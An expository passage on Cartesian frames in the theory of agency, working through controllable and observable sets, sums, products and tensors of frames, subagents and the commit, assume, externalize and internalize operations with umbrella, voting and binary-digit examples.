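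Still, real agents always face something like the meteor. A person walking to the umbrella stand may have a stroke on the way. Under the strict definition, nobody controls anything unless such cases are set aside, so it is little help in describing how much control people have in practice. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) keeps the strict notions, defines them separately for each of several agents, and adds a weaker one called manageability. An agent manages a property if it can ensure that property with a stated degree of certainty, conditional on how the other agents behave. This requires probabilities, which frames lack. Garrabrant and colleagues list adding a probability measure over environment options as future work.

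The agent in the meteor frame can observe rain, sun and the meteor, along with every combination of them, eight sets in all. It can "observe" the meteor even though it is never born in the world where the meteor strikes. Every row has $m$ in the meteor column, so the agent trivially carries out every conditional policy about the meteor.

### Why nothing is both controllable and observable

In all three umbrella frames, no set is both controllable and observable. The same is true of every frame whose environment has at least one option. The proof uses the lemma that if $S$ is observable, every column lies entirely inside $S$ or entirely outside it.

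To prove the lemma, suppose that some column $e$ is mixed, so there are rows $a_0$ and $a_1$ with $a_0 \cdot e$ outside $S$ and $a_1 \cdot e$ inside $S$. Since $S$ is observable, some row $a$ carries out the policy "if $S$, do $a_0$, and if not, do $a_1$". The next step is to determine whether $a \cdot e$ lies in $S$.

- If it lies in $S$, then $a$ copies $a_0$ there, so $a \cdot e = a_0 \cdot e$, which is outside $S$.
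- If it lies outside $S$, then $a$ copies $a_1$ there, so $a \cdot e = a_1 \cdot e$, which is inside $S$.

Both cases are contradictory, so no column is mixed.

To prove the theorem, suppose the agent controls $S$, and let $e$ be any column. Some row ensures $S$, so its entry in column $e$ is inside $S$. Another row prevents $S$, so its entry in column $e$ is outside $S$. The column is therefore mixed, and by the lemma $S$ is not observable.

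The person cannot adopt the policy "if I carry the umbrella, leave it, and if I leave it, carry it". A cleverer person couldn't either, because no row added to the table would carry out this policy.

The theorem requires at least one column but assumes nothing about the rows. An agent with no options can ensure nothing, so it controls nothing and the theorem holds trivially. The theorem fails when the agent has options but the environment has none. Every statement about "every column" is then vacuously true, so every set is ensurable, preventable and observable at once. In the later post, Garrabrant reproves the theorem using the division into two agents and shows that, up to equivalence, this is the only frame where it fails.

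A companion result applies even if the agent can ensure $S$ but not prevent it. If $S$ is both observable and ensurable, then every world in the matrix lies in $S$, so $S$ happens whatever the agent does. The row that ensures $S$ has an entry in $S$ in every column. Because $S$ is observable, no column contains worlds both inside and outside $S$, so every column lies entirely in $S$.

The converse of the lemma fails, because an agent can have no influence over a fact and still be unable to observe it. In the two-row umbrella frame, the rain column lies wholly inside $\{ur, nr\}$ and the sun column wholly outside it, so the person has no influence over whether it rains, yet cannot observe it.

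The sets an agent can control vary from frame to frame, but the incompatibility between control and observation holds however one divides the world into agent and environment. This makes it a good candidate for the kind of description-invariant feature of agency that Garrabrant was looking for. He also takes it as a hint about time, since what an agent observes must in some sense come before what it controls. A frame on its own captures only what the agent can condition all of its choices on, so representing an agent that learns as it goes requires additional constructions.

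### Blind gods and all-seeing bystanders

Two frames are the extreme cases of the theorem. The bystander's frame has a single row containing all four umbrella worlds. The only pair of options to test is that row with itself, and the row carries out every conditional policy built from that pair. The bystander can therefore observe all sixteen sets, but it controls none. The reverse frame has one column and a row for each world. Its agent controls every set except the empty set and $W$. By the lemma, it cannot observe any of these fourteen sets, because each of them splits the only column.

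Both results are counterintuitive. An agent that can bring about any world ought to know what is going on, and an agent that can do nothing seems, if anything, blind.

Adding an option can also remove an agent's observations. Suppose the person who looks out of the window gains a fifth option, staying in bed, which she must choose before she opens the curtains. This adds a row with two new worlds, $br$ and $bs$. The policy "stay in bed if it rains, and otherwise carry the umbrella" has no row, so she can no longer observe rain, even though she sees as much through the window as before. She could observe rain again if she looked before deciding about bed, but that frame needs nine rows, one for each combination of three things to do in the rain and three in the sun. Adding rows never removes a controllable set, and deleting columns never removes a controllable set or an observable one.

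In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant defends these results by pointing out that the framework takes an agent's choices as basic. The nearest thing to an input is then the answer to the question "What can I condition my choices on?" Observability in this sense is a property of the agent's whole set of options, not an act such as turning on the Weather Channel. An agent with only one option can vacuously condition it on anything. If an agent has too many options, it could use them to falsify whatever it was conditioning on.

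The defence works better for the all-powerful agent than for the bystander. If an agent's choice settles a fact, asking the agent to wait for that fact before choosing is contradictory. But there is no contradiction in saying that the bystander observes nothing. One could exclude the bystander's case by requiring that the agent have options that differ inside $S$ and options that differ outside it. This would also stop the unborn agent from observing the meteor. But then $W$ would no longer count as observable, because no worlds lie outside it, so an agent could observe rain and observe sun without observing "rain or sun". Garrabrant's definition includes the vacuous cases and keeps the simple rules for combining observations.

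### Where this departs from ordinary usage

We ordinarily say that people can know things they never act on. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint (2021) rejects a definition of knowledge as whatever produces effective goal-directed action. In his counterexample, a ship's crew maps a coastline accurately, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. Flint finds it strange to deny that the map was knowledge.

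This objection applies only in part to observables. A frame lists what the agent could do, so the crew need not have acted on the map. They observed the shape of the coast if, for every pair of their options, they could have chosen between the two depending on that shape. A frame cannot describe knowledge that belongs to nobody with a choice to make, such as the map lying in an empty cabin. And if the crew had no options, then under the definition they would observe every coast in the world, mapped or not.

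Linking information to choice in this way is less odd than the bystander example makes it look. In a comment on Flint's post, John Wentworth describes a medieval smith who would like to treat his iron differently depending on its composition. One can model the smith's ignorance as a constraint on his choices, like a budget, because he must treat two kinds of iron the same way if he cannot tell them apart. Giving him a paper whose symbols vary with the composition loosens the constraint. In a frame, the paper would add rows, just as the window did.

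A set of worlds is either observable or not, whereas Wentworth's constraint can loosen gradually. Suppose the person with the umbrella relies on a weather forecast that is sometimes wrong. She can follow the forecast, defy it or ignore it, but no row has her carrying the umbrella in exactly the rainy columns, since in some of those the forecast was for sun. So she cannot observe rain, whether the forecast is almost always right or no better than a coin toss. She can observe the forecast, but only if the worlds in $W$ include it, so what is observable depends on how much detail the worlds contain. Garrabrant hoped that deriving inputs and outputs from choices would lead to partial and approximate versions of them, but this definition of observability is exact.

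## Combining agents and finding agents inside agents

Each frame so far has had one agent and an environment that contains everyone else. If the boundary can go anywhere, it should also be possible to draw it around two agents together, or around one member of a group, and work out the new frame from the old ones. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, a post in Garrabrant's series, describes a mining robot and a drilling robot whose decisions an AI supervisor can take over. The sum applies when the supervisor picks one robot and chooses its action while the other runs by itself. The product applies when a human operator picks the robot and the supervisor chooses only the action. The tensor applies when the supervisor controls both robots at once. Below, $C = (A, E, \cdot)$ and $D = (B, F, \star)$ are frames over the same world set.

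### The options of either agent

The sum lists the options of both agents in one table:

$$C \oplus D = (A \sqcup B,\ E \times F,\ \diamond), \qquad a \diamond (e,f) = a \cdot e, \quad b \diamond (e,f) = b \star f$$

The symbol $\sqcup$ means that options from $A$ and $B$ stay separate even if they share a label. A column of the sum is a pair $(e, f)$, where $e$ is what the environment does if the agent takes one of $C$'s options and $f$ is what it does if the agent takes one of $D$'s.

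Garrabrant (2020), in *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors*, applies this to Alice, who is playing a prisoner's dilemma with Bob. The worlds are her payoffs. If she has committed to cooperating, her frame is the single row $(2\ \ 0)$, with one column for Bob cooperating and one for Bob defecting. If she has committed to defecting, it is $(3\ \ 1)$. The sum of these two frames is

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Bob copies Alice | Bob does the opposite |
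|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The sum of the two committed Alices has four columns, but the frame of the ordinary Alice, who can make either move, has only the first two. The other two require Bob to react to a move he cannot see, and Garrabrant calls such columns spurious environments.

The product gives the choice of frame to the environment:

$$C \mathbin{\&} D = (A \times B,\ E \sqcup F,\ \diamond), \qquad (a,b) \diamond e = a \cdot e, \quad (a,b) \diamond f = b \star f$$

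The agent doesn't know in advance which of the two situations it will be in, so each of its options is a pair, with one instruction for each situation. Garrabrant shows in his slides that the umbrella frame with a look out of the window is the product of a rain frame and a sun frame:

$$\begin{pmatrix} ur \\ nr \end{pmatrix} \mathbin{\&} \begin{pmatrix} us \\ ns \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} ur & us \\ ur & ns \\ nr & us \\ nr & ns \end{pmatrix}$$

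In the ordering by morphisms, the sum is the weakest agent that is at least as strong as both of the originals, and the product is the strongest agent that is at most as strong as both. The product has four rows and its factors have two each, but it is no stronger than either factor because the person in the product has to be ready for either kind of weather, whereas the person in the rain frame is certain of rain. Swapping the roles of agent and environment turns each operation into the other, so $C \mathbin{\&} D = (C^* \oplus D^*)^*$.

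### Two agents as a team

The tensor describes what two agents can do when they work together. Its options are pairs, one choice for each member, and its environments are morphisms:

$$C \otimes D = (A \times B,\ \hom(C, D^*),\ \diamond), \qquad (a,b) \diamond (g,h) = a \cdot h(b) = b \star g(a)$$

Here $\hom(C, D^*)$ is the set of morphisms from $C$ to the dual of $D$. Each morphism describes one way the rest of the environment could be when two people, say Alice and Bob, become a team. Bob used to be part of Alice's environment, so what remains without him must turn each of his choices $b$ into a complete environment for her. This gives a function $h$ from $B$ to $E$. Likewise, what remains without Alice must turn each of her choices $a$ into a complete environment for Bob, which gives a function $g$ from $A$ to $F$. Both functions describe the same remainder, so they must give the same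 world for every pair of choices, which is the adjointness condition for a morphism from $C$ to $D^*$.

An easy way to find these morphisms by hand is to draw a grid with Alice's options down the side and Bob's along the top, and put a world in each cell. Apart from duplicates, the grid is one environment of the tensor exactly when every column of the grid is a column of Alice's frame and every row is a column of Bob's frame.

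*Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* has an example in which Jack, Kate and Luke vote at the same time on whether to hold a party. There are eight worlds, named after whoever votes in favour, with $\varepsilon$ for the world where nobody does. Jack's frame is

| | Neither of the others | Kate | Luke | Kate and Luke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack for | $J$ | $JK$ | $JL$ | $JKL$ |
| Jack against | $\varepsilon$ | $K$ | $L$ | $KL$ |

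and Kate's has the same pattern. There are 16 candidates for $g$ and 16 for $h$, but only two of the 256 pairs are morphisms. The tensor is therefore

| | Luke against | Luke for |
|---|---|---|
| Both for | $JK$ | $JKL$ |
| Only Jack for | $J$ | $JL$ |
| Only Kate for | $K$ | $KL$ |
| Neither for | $\varepsilon$ | $L$ |

This is the dual of Luke's frame, as expected, because Jack and Kate together are Luke's environment. No column has Luke copying Jack. If one did, then with Kate in favour, reading down the grid would give $JKL$ and then $K$, and Jack's frame has no such column.

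Garrabrant and colleagues note that the operations exactly match those of linear logic, where $\&$ and $\otimes$ are two kinds of "and" and $\oplus$ is a kind of "or".

### Too many environments, or none

The voting example works out neatly because each world records how everybody voted. Garrabrant's other example in *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors* is less obliging. Two players each have a button that destroys the Earth, and the worlds are 0 (destroyed) and 1 (not destroyed). Each player's frame is

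$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

with pressing as the top row and the other player pressing as the left column. In the grid for the two of them, every cell where somebody presses must hold 0, but the cell where neither presses can hold 1 or 0. The tensor therefore has two columns. In one, the Earth survives if both refrain, and in the other it is destroyed whatever they do. The second column is spurious if there are only two buttons.

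Garrabrant points out that such columns are spurious only because of how we interpret the frames. Both columns of the tensor would be right if a third person also had a button, and all four columns of Alice's sum would be right if Bob could see her move. The operations use only the matrices, which don't record how many buttons there are in the story.

A version of the party vote shows how much can be missing. Suppose the majority decides and the worlds record only whether there is a party ($Y$) or not ($N$). Jack's frame and Kate's then both reduce to

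$$\begin{pmatrix} N & Y & Y \\ N & N & Y \end{pmatrix}$$

in which voting for the party makes a difference only in the middle column. The tensor of the two has six columns:

| | Luke dictates: no | Majority, Luke against | Kate dictates | Jack dictates | Majority, Luke for | Luke dictates: yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both for | $N$ | $Y$ | $Y$ | $Y$ | $Y$ | $Y$ |
| Only Jack for | $N$ | $N$ | $N$ | $Y$ | $Y$ | $Y$ |
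| Only Kate for | $N$ | $N$ | $Y$ | $N$ | $Y$ | $Y$ |
| Neither for | $N$ | $N$ | $N$ | $N$ | $N$ | $Y$ |

These are all the ways a party can depend on two votes if a vote in favour never prevents it. Only two of them can happen under majority rule. The column headings come from another voting system in *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, in which somebody flips a coin after the vote. On heads the majority decides, and on tails a randomly picked voter decides alone. All six columns can happen under that system, but Jack's and Kate's frames are each the same as under majority rule. So the two frames don't determine what the team of Jack and Kate looks like. The tensor includes every way the two agents could fit into each other's environments, whether or not that way makes sense in the case at hand.

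The tensor can also have no environments. Suppose Alice can ensure a set $S$ of worlds by doing $a$, and Bob can prevent $S$ by doing $b$. In any environment $(g,h)$, the team's option $(a,b)$ would lead to a world equal to both $a \cdot h(b)$, which is in $S$, and $b \star g(a)$, which is not, so no environment can exist.

A tensor typically has no environments when the two agents overlap. Jack can ensure that he votes for the party and can also prevent it, so the tensor of his frame with itself has four options and no environments. By the same argument, the tensor of any frame with itself has no environments if the frame's agent controls something. Checking for environments can miss an overlap, though. The two button players have identical frames, and neither can guarantee that the Earth survives, so the tensor of that frame with itself has environments, and the matrix doesn't show whether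 the two copies stand for two people or one.

### Deleting the spurious columns

Garrabrant responds to the spurious columns by allowing the modeller to delete some of them. A sub-sum of $C$ and $D$ keeps all the rows of $C \oplus D$ and some subset $X$ of its columns, on the condition that the rows from $A$ alone still give a frame equivalent to $C$ and the rows from $B$ alone still give one equivalent to $D$. (Equivalence here means biextensional equivalence.)

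Alice's sum has four columns, so there are sixteen subsets of columns. The top row has to keep both a 2 and a 0, and the bottom row both a 3 and a 1, which leaves seven. These include the ordinary prisoner's dilemma and a frame with only the two spurious columns, in which Bob either copies Alice or does the opposite. The condition stops the modeller from deleting too much, but it doesn't identify which sub-sum matches the situation being modelled.

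A sub-tensor keeps all the rows of $C \otimes D$ and a subset $X$ of its columns. The condition this time is that moving either member's choice back into the environment gives the other member's original frame, again up to equivalence:

$$C \simeq (A,\ B \times X,\ \bullet_C), \qquad D \simeq (B,\ A \times X,\ \bullet_D)$$

where $a \bullet_C (b,x)$ and $b \bullet_D (a,x)$ are both the world in row $(a,b)$ and column $x$. In the button case there are two sub-tensors, one with the spurious column and one without. Deleting the other column would leave no world in which the Earth survives, and then neither player's frame could be recovered. For the party under majority rule, the columns "Majority, Luke against" and "Majority, Luke for" form a sub-tensor on their own, and it is the one a modeller would want.

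When both frames have nonempty environments, at least one sub-sum exists, because the full sum qualifies. However, two frames may have no sub-tensor. This happens when each frame contains at least one world but their tensor has no columns to select from, and the two agents then cannot form a team in this sense.

### What makes one agent a subagent of another

One can also start with a large agent and look for smaller ones inside it. Garrabrant and colleagues define subagents in two ways and prove them equivalent. The first uses the frame $\bot$, whose agent simply picks the world. $C$ is a subagent of $D$, written $C \triangleleft D$, if every morphism $\phi : C \to \bot$ factors through $D$, meaning that there are morphisms $\phi_0 : C \to D$ and $\phi_1 : D \to \bot$ with

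$$\phi = \phi_1 \circ \phi_0.$$

A morphism from a frame to $\bot$ amounts to choosing one column of that frame, so the definition requires that for every column $e$ of $C$ there be a column $f$ of $D$ and a morphism $(g,h)$ from $C$ to $D$ with $h(f) = e$.

Let $C$ be the frame of a football player and $D$ the frame of his team. A column of $C$ fixes everything the player doesn't choose, including what his teammates, the opponents and the referee do. A column of $D$ fixes only what the opponents and the referee do. A morphism from $C$ to $D$ is then one way for the teammates to play. Its forward map $g$ adds the teammates' play to the player's choice, which gives a choice for the whole team. Its backward map $h$ adds the teammates' play to what the opponents and the referee do, which gives a column of $C$. The player is a subagent of the team because every situation he can face combines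 some way for his teammates to play with something the opponents and the referee can do.

The second definition is named after currying, the mathematical step of turning a function with two inputs into a function that takes one input and returns a function of the other. $C$ is a subagent of $D$ if there is a frame $Z = (A, X, \diamond)$ whose "worlds" are the options of $D$, such that $C$ is equivalent to the frame

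$$D^\circ(Z) = (A,\ X \times F,\ \bullet), \qquad a \bullet (x,f) = (a \diamond x) \star f.$$

The subagent plays a game, $Z$, whose outcome is what the larger agent does. For the football player, the rows of $Z$ are his options, the columns are the ways his teammates can play, and each cell holds an option of the team. The formula takes the team's option from $Z$ and gives the result of playing it against the opposition $f$. The player's environment therefore includes both his teammates and his opponents.

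One can check this with the party vote. The frame for the team of Jack and Kate has four rows, one for each of the team's options, and two columns for Luke's vote. Jack's game inside the team has two rows for his vote and two columns for Kate's, and each of its four cells holds one of the team's options. Replacing each cell with the matching row of the team's frame gives two rows and four columns (Kate's vote combined with Luke's), which is Jack's original frame.

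To derive the second definition from the first, let the columns of $Z$ be all the morphisms from $C$ to $D$, with $a \diamond (g,h) = g(a)$. The column of $D^\circ(Z)$ for $(g,h)$ and $f$ has entries $g(a) \star f = a \cdot h(f)$, so it is a copy of the column $h(f)$ of $C$. By the first definition, every column of $C$ appears in this way, so the two frames differ only by duplicate columns. Conversely, every column $x$ of $Z$ gives a morphism from $D^\circ(Z)$ to $D$ that sends $a$ to $a \diamond x$ and $f$ to $(x,f)$, and together these morphisms reach every column of $D^\circ(Z)$.

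### Commitments and team members

Under this definition, the driver who has promised herself not to take the countryside road is also a subagent of the driver who can still take any of the three roads, though few people would call her one. Garrabrant and colleagues find it interesting that one notion covers both how a member relates to a group and how an agent that has made a commitment relates to the same agent before it. They also distinguish between these two relations.

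An additive subagent faces the same environment with fewer options. Formally, $C \triangleleft_+ D$ if there are sets $X \subseteq Y$ and $T$ and a function $f : Y \times T \to W$ such that

$$C \simeq (X, T, f) \quad \text{and} \quad D \simeq (Y, T, f).$$

For the driver, $Y$ is the set of three roads, $X$ is the set of two and $T$ is the weather.

A multiplicative subagent settles part of a larger agent's choice. Formally, $C \triangleleft_\times D$ if there are sets $X$, $Y$ and $T$ and a function $f : X \times Y \times T \to W$ such that

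$$C \simeq (X,\ Y \times T,\ f) \quad \text{and} \quad D \simeq (X \times Y,\ T,\ f).$$

In the football case, $X$ holds the player's options, $Y$ his teammates' and $T$ the state of the opposition. Both frames come from the same function $f$ and differ only in whether $Y$ belongs to the environment or the agent.

The game $Z$ also distinguishes additive from multiplicative subagents. A subagent is additive if some choice of $Z$ has a single column, so that the subagent's choice alone fixes what the larger agent does. It is multiplicative if some choice of $Z$ contains every option of the larger agent, so that the subagent and its partners can together do anything the larger agent could do.

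Additive and multiplicative subagents are named after sub-sums and sub-tensors. $C$ is an additive subagent of $D$ exactly when $D$ is equivalent to a sub-sum of $C$ and some other frame, such as the frame of a driver committed to the countryside road. It is a multiplicative subagent exactly when $D$ is equivalent to a sub-tensor of $C$ and some other frame, such as the frame of the rest of the team.

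### Every subagent is a team member after a commitment

These two relations are enough to build every case of subagency. The decomposition theorem, which Garrabrant and colleagues prove, is that $C_0 \triangleleft C_1$ if and only if there is a frame $C_2$ such that

$$C_0 \triangleleft_\times C_2 \triangleleft_+ C_1.$$

For the proof, suppose $C_0 \triangleleft C_1$. By the currying definition, there is a frame $Z$ over the options of $C_1$ such that $C_0 \simeq C_1^\circ(Z)$. Let $C_2$ be $C_1$ restricted to the options that appear in $Z$. Since $C_2$ has the same environment as $C_1$ and a subset of its options, $C_2 \triangleleft_+ C_1$.

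The entries of $Z$ are now exactly the options of $C_2$. The frames $C_1^\circ(Z)$ and $C_2^\circ(Z)$ are identical, because their entries don't depend on the deleted rows. So $C_0 \simeq C_2^\circ(Z)$, and since $Z$ contains every option of $C_2$, it follows that $C_0 \triangleleft_\times C_2$.

For the converse, additive and multiplicative subagents are both subagents, so it is enough to show that a subagent of a subagent is a subagent. Every morphism from $C_0$ to $\bot$ factors through $C_2$. The second factor is a morphism from $C_2$ to $\bot$, which factors through $C_1$, so the original morphism does too.

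As an illustration, suppose that Ann and Ben share the car and the three roads, and that they have ruled out the highway. They take the seaside road only if both ask for it, and otherwise the countryside road. Here $C_1$ is the frame with three roads, $C_2$ is the frame with the seaside and countryside roads, and $C_0$ is Ann's frame, which after merging duplicates is

| | Ben: seaside, rain | Ben: seaside, cloud | Ben: seaside, sun | Ben: countryside |
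|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Ann: countryside | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The commitment rules out the highway's value of 5 in the rain, and Ann can't guarantee the seaside road because of Ben. Here the two steps correspond to things that happened. In other cases, the theorem may supply an intermediate agent that nobody would have thought of.

It would be natural to read $C \triangleleft D$ as "$C$ is smaller than $D$", but this fails, because two frames that are not equivalent can each be a subagent of the other. Suppose Alice may choose cake, choose pie, or leave the decision to Bob:

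$$\begin{pmatrix} x & x \\ y & y \\ x & y \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix}$$

The frame on the left is Alice's, where $x$ is cake, $y$ is pie and the columns are what Bob would pick. The frame on the right belongs to Alice and Bob as a pair, who together pick a dessert. Alice is a subagent of the pair because she is a member of it. But if Alice commits to not asking Bob, she loses her third row, the two columns become duplicates, and merging them gives the frame on the right. So the pair's frame is also a subagent of Alice's. Subagency alone therefore does not always determine which of two agents is the part and which is the whole.

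### Agents that overlap

Garrabrant and colleagues consider subagency the "most intriguing feature" of the theory. Their example is a corporation, which is a single agent at one level of description, a group of departments such as sales and finance at a lower level, and individual employees below that. A personal assistant may be a subagent of the sales department and of the corporation but not of the finance department.

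An ordinary game in normal form cannot include both an agent and one of its parts as players, because it assigns an outcome to every combination of the players' strategies. If the sales department and its assistant were both players, there would have to be an outcome for the case in which the department's strategy has the assistant file a report and the assistant's own strategy is not to file it. The modeller has to pick one level and use it throughout. Cooperative game theory allows coalitions to overlap, but it builds them from a fixed list of individual players, so the modeller still decides at the outset who the basic agents are.

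Frames can represent overlapping agents without the contradiction because each agent gets its own table, and the tables share only the set of worlds. In the party vote, the team of Jack and Kate and the team of Kate and Luke are both frames over the same eight worlds, and Kate is a multiplicative subagent of both. Jack is not a subagent of the second team, because he can ensure that he votes in favour and that team cannot, so there is no morphism from his frame to theirs. The tensor is the one operation that would treat the two teams as independent partners, and here it has no environments, since one team could have Kate vote for the party while the other has her vote against it.

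This matters for philosophers who study how individual and group rationality are related. Some of them hold that rational individuals can form an irrational group and irrational individuals a rational one. Garrabrant and colleagues describe one approach that calls a group rational if its members all succeed, which leaves the group with no actions of its own. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective one, defines both over the same alternatives. In a frame, the group has its own options, which can differ from those of its members, so one could hold it to the same standard as an individual. Garrabrant and colleagues also ask whether a group's members share its values, and which members it is most important to keep aligned with those values. Frames leave out values, so we can't yet use them to answer either question.

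## Moving part of the agent across the boundary

The definitions of additive and multiplicative subagents compare two given frames. Garrabrant and colleagues also define four operations that make new frames from a single frame $C = (A, E, \cdot)$ over $W$. Committing and assuming delete options on one side of the boundary, while externalizing and internalizing move a choice across it.

### The four operations

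Committing keeps some of the agent's options and drops the rest. For a subset $B$ of $A$,

$$\mathrm{Commit}^B(C) = (B, E, \star), \qquad b \star e = b \cdot e.$$

The result is an additive subagent of $C$, like the driver who has ruled out the countryside road. Assuming does the same to the environment. For a subset $F$ of $E$,

$$\mathrm{Assume}^F(C) = (A, F, \star), \qquad a \star f = a \cdot f.$$

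This operation gives an agent back its controllable sets when we assume that no meteor strikes. The agent keeps all its rows and faces fewer columns, so it is at least as strong as before. In the dual frame, where the agent and environment swap roles, the assumption is a commitment. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore call the result an additive super-environment of $C$.

Externalizing starts from a partition $B$ of the agent's options. Write $A/B$ for the set of functions $q$ that pick one option from each part, so that $q(b)$ is a member of $b$. Then

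$$\mathrm{External}^B(C) = (A/B,\ B \times E,\ \star), \qquad q \star (b, e) = q(b) \cdot e.$$

The environment now picks the part, and the agent's options are plans that name one member of every part. Suppose the driver with three roads lets a passenger decide between the coast (the seaside road) and inland (the highway or the countryside road). She has two plans left, and after merging duplicate columns her frame is

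| | Coast, rain | Coast, cloud | Coast, sun | Inland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway if inland | 1 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Countryside if inland | 1 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

A companion operation produces the passenger's frame:

$$\mathrm{External}^{/B}(C) = (B,\ A/B \times E,\ \diamond), \qquad b \diamond (q, e) = q(b) \cdot e.$$

Both are multiplicative subagents of $C$, and $C$ is equivalent to one of their sub-tensors, so the driver and the passenger together have the original choice of three roads. Garrabrant and colleagues explain the two roles by describing a team of two players. The first player narrows down what the team does without fully determining it, so a part of a partition represents that player's choice. The second player decides whatever the first has left open, so a function represents the second player's choice.

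Internalizing goes the other way. For a partition $F$ of the environment's options,

$$\mathrm{Internal}^F(C) = (F \times A,\ E/F,\ \star), \qquad (f, a) \star q = a \cdot q(f).$$

After internalizing, the agent chooses the part $f$ as well as its own option $a$, and the environment chooses only a plan that picks one option from each part. $C$ is a multiplicative subagent of the resulting frame. Internalizing in a frame is the same as externalizing in its dual.

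### Why repeating an operation changes nothing

Committing and assuming can be repeated as defined, since keeping only the options in $B$ a second time deletes nothing. Externalizing is harder to repeat, because afterwards the agent's options are functions in $A/B$, and $B$ is no longer a partition of them. Internalizing has the same problem on the environment's side. Garrabrant solves this by restating all four operations in terms of worlds, which stay the same from frame to frame. Committing to a set $S$ of worlds keeps only the rows that lie entirely inside $S$, and assuming $S$ keeps only the columns that do. Externalizing a partition $V$ of $W$ groups two options together if, in every column, they lead to worlds in the same part of $V$, and then externalizes the resulting partition of options. Internalizing $V$ groups the columns in the same way.

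In this form all four operations are idempotent, so applying one a second time leaves the frame unchanged. After a commitment to $S$, every remaining row lies inside $S$, so a second commitment deletes nothing. The same holds for assuming. After $V$ has moved into the environment, all the agent's remaining options agree about $V$ in each column, so they form a single part. If $V$ is moved again, the environment can pick only that part and the agent chooses from the same options as before. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the choice as already external. Internalizing is idempotent by the same argument in the dual frame.

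The restated operations need some care. In the umbrella frame with two rows, neither row guarantees rain and neither guarantees sun. If the person rules out the rows that guarantee rain, she keeps both rows, but if she commits to sun, she has none left.

### Handing over the weather and taking it back

Externalizing and internalizing are not inverses. In the same two-row frame, let $V$ be the question of whether it rains. Externalizing the weather does nothing, because the person's two options agree about the weather in each column. Internalizing it gives a frame with one column and four rows, $ur$, $nr$, $us$ and $ns$, in which the agent chooses both the weather and the umbrella.

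Now externalize the weather from this larger agent. Its options fall into a rainy part and a sunny part, with two options in each, so there are four functions that pick one from each part. The environment picks the part. The result is

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| $ur$ if rain, $us$ if sun | $ur$ | $us$ |
| $nr$ if rain, $ns$ if sun | $nr$ | $ns$ |
| $ur$ if rain, $ns$ if sun | $ur$ | $ns$ |
| $nr$ if rain, $us$ if sun | $nr$ | $us$ |

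This is the frame of a person who looks out of the window before deciding. An agent that gives up a choice by externalizing it keeps a separate instruction for each way the choice could go, so after the round trip she can see the weather.

If she can already see the weather, the round trip gives back the frame she started with. Garrabrant proves that this holds in general. Provided the agent has at least one option, it can observe a finite partition $V$ (that is, observe every part of it) exactly when

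$$C \simeq \mathrm{External}^V(\mathrm{Internal}^V(C)).$$

A reader of Garrabrant's series suggested that externalizing $V$ would make it observable even without internalizing it first. Garrabrant's counterexample is the two-row frame. Externalizing the weather leaves that frame unchanged, so the person still cannot see the rain.

### Three digits and eight splits

Suppose that Mia, Noor and Otto each set one digit of a three-digit binary number, without seeing what the others do. Mia sets the first digit, Noor the second and Otto the third, so $W$ has eight worlds, from 000 to 111. (The party vote has the same structure, with votes for digits.) Each person can go in the agent or in the environment, which gives eight splits. With Mia in the agent and the other two in the environment, the frame is

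| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia: 0 | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 |
| Mia: 1 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |

Each world fills exactly one cell in all eight frames. How much the agent can control and observe depends only on how many people it contains:

| People in the agent | Splits | Rows × columns | Controllable sets | Observable sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 × 8 | 0 | 256 |
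| One | 3 | 2 × 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Two | 3 | 4 × 2 | 110 | 2 |
| Three | 1 | 8 × 1 | 254 | 2 |

The agent controls a set if the set contains one whole row and is disjoint from another. With nobody in the agent, there is only one row, so the agent controls no sets. With one person, the two rows partition $W$, so the only sets that contain one row and miss the other are the rows themselves. Mia alone therefore controls only the events "the first digit is 0" and "the first digit is 1". With all three people, each row is a single world, so the agent controls every set except the empty set and $W$.

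For two people, there are four rows of two worlds each. A set that contains no whole row has at most one world from each row, giving 3 options per row and $3^4 = 81$ such sets. Likewise, 81 sets have at least one world from every row. Sixteen sets are in both groups because they have exactly one world from each row. That leaves $256 - 81 - 81 + 16 = 110$ sets that contain at least one whole row and miss at least one other.

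The agent with nobody in it has only one option, so it trivially observes all 256 sets. The other agents observe only the empty set and $W$. When the agent is one or two people, any two of its rows differ in every column, because each world records the agent's own digits. No row can match one of two different rows in some columns and the other in the rest, because it would have to give the same people different digits in different columns. When the agent is all three people, there is only one column, and every set other than the empty set and $W$ contains some of that column's worlds but not others.

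No event is controllable under all seven splits that put somebody in the agent, because Mia alone controls only events about the first digit and Noor alone controls only events about the second. In fact, no event is controllable under more than four of the eight splits. The splits form four pairs, with agent and environment swapped within each pair. If one side can ensure an event, the other side cannot prevent it, so an event is controllable under at most one split in each pair.

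Some events are controllable under four of the eight splits. "The first digit is 1" is controllable whenever Mia is in the agent, and "at least two digits are 1" is controllable whenever the agent contains two or three people. "The digits add up to an even number" is controllable only when all three people are in the agent, because anyone left out can flip the answer. So on this world set, anyone who calls an event controllable has to say who is in the agent. Under each of the eight splits, though, no event is both controllable and observable.

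These frames also assume that nobody sees anybody else's digit, and externalizing does not preserve that assumption. Externalizing the first digit from the team of three splits the team's eight options into two parts of four. Noor and Otto's plans each pick one option from each part, so they have $4 \times 4 = 16$ plans instead of four. They can now observe Mia's digit, and they control 196 sets instead of 110. The formula includes every combination because a partition by the first digit doesn't show which option in one part corresponds to which in the other. To get the blind version back, Noor and Otto have to commit to the four plans that ignore Mia's digit. "Mia is in the environment" therefore fits at least two frames over the same eight worlds, which differ in whether Noor and Otto can observe her digit.

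### Yosef and Zoe

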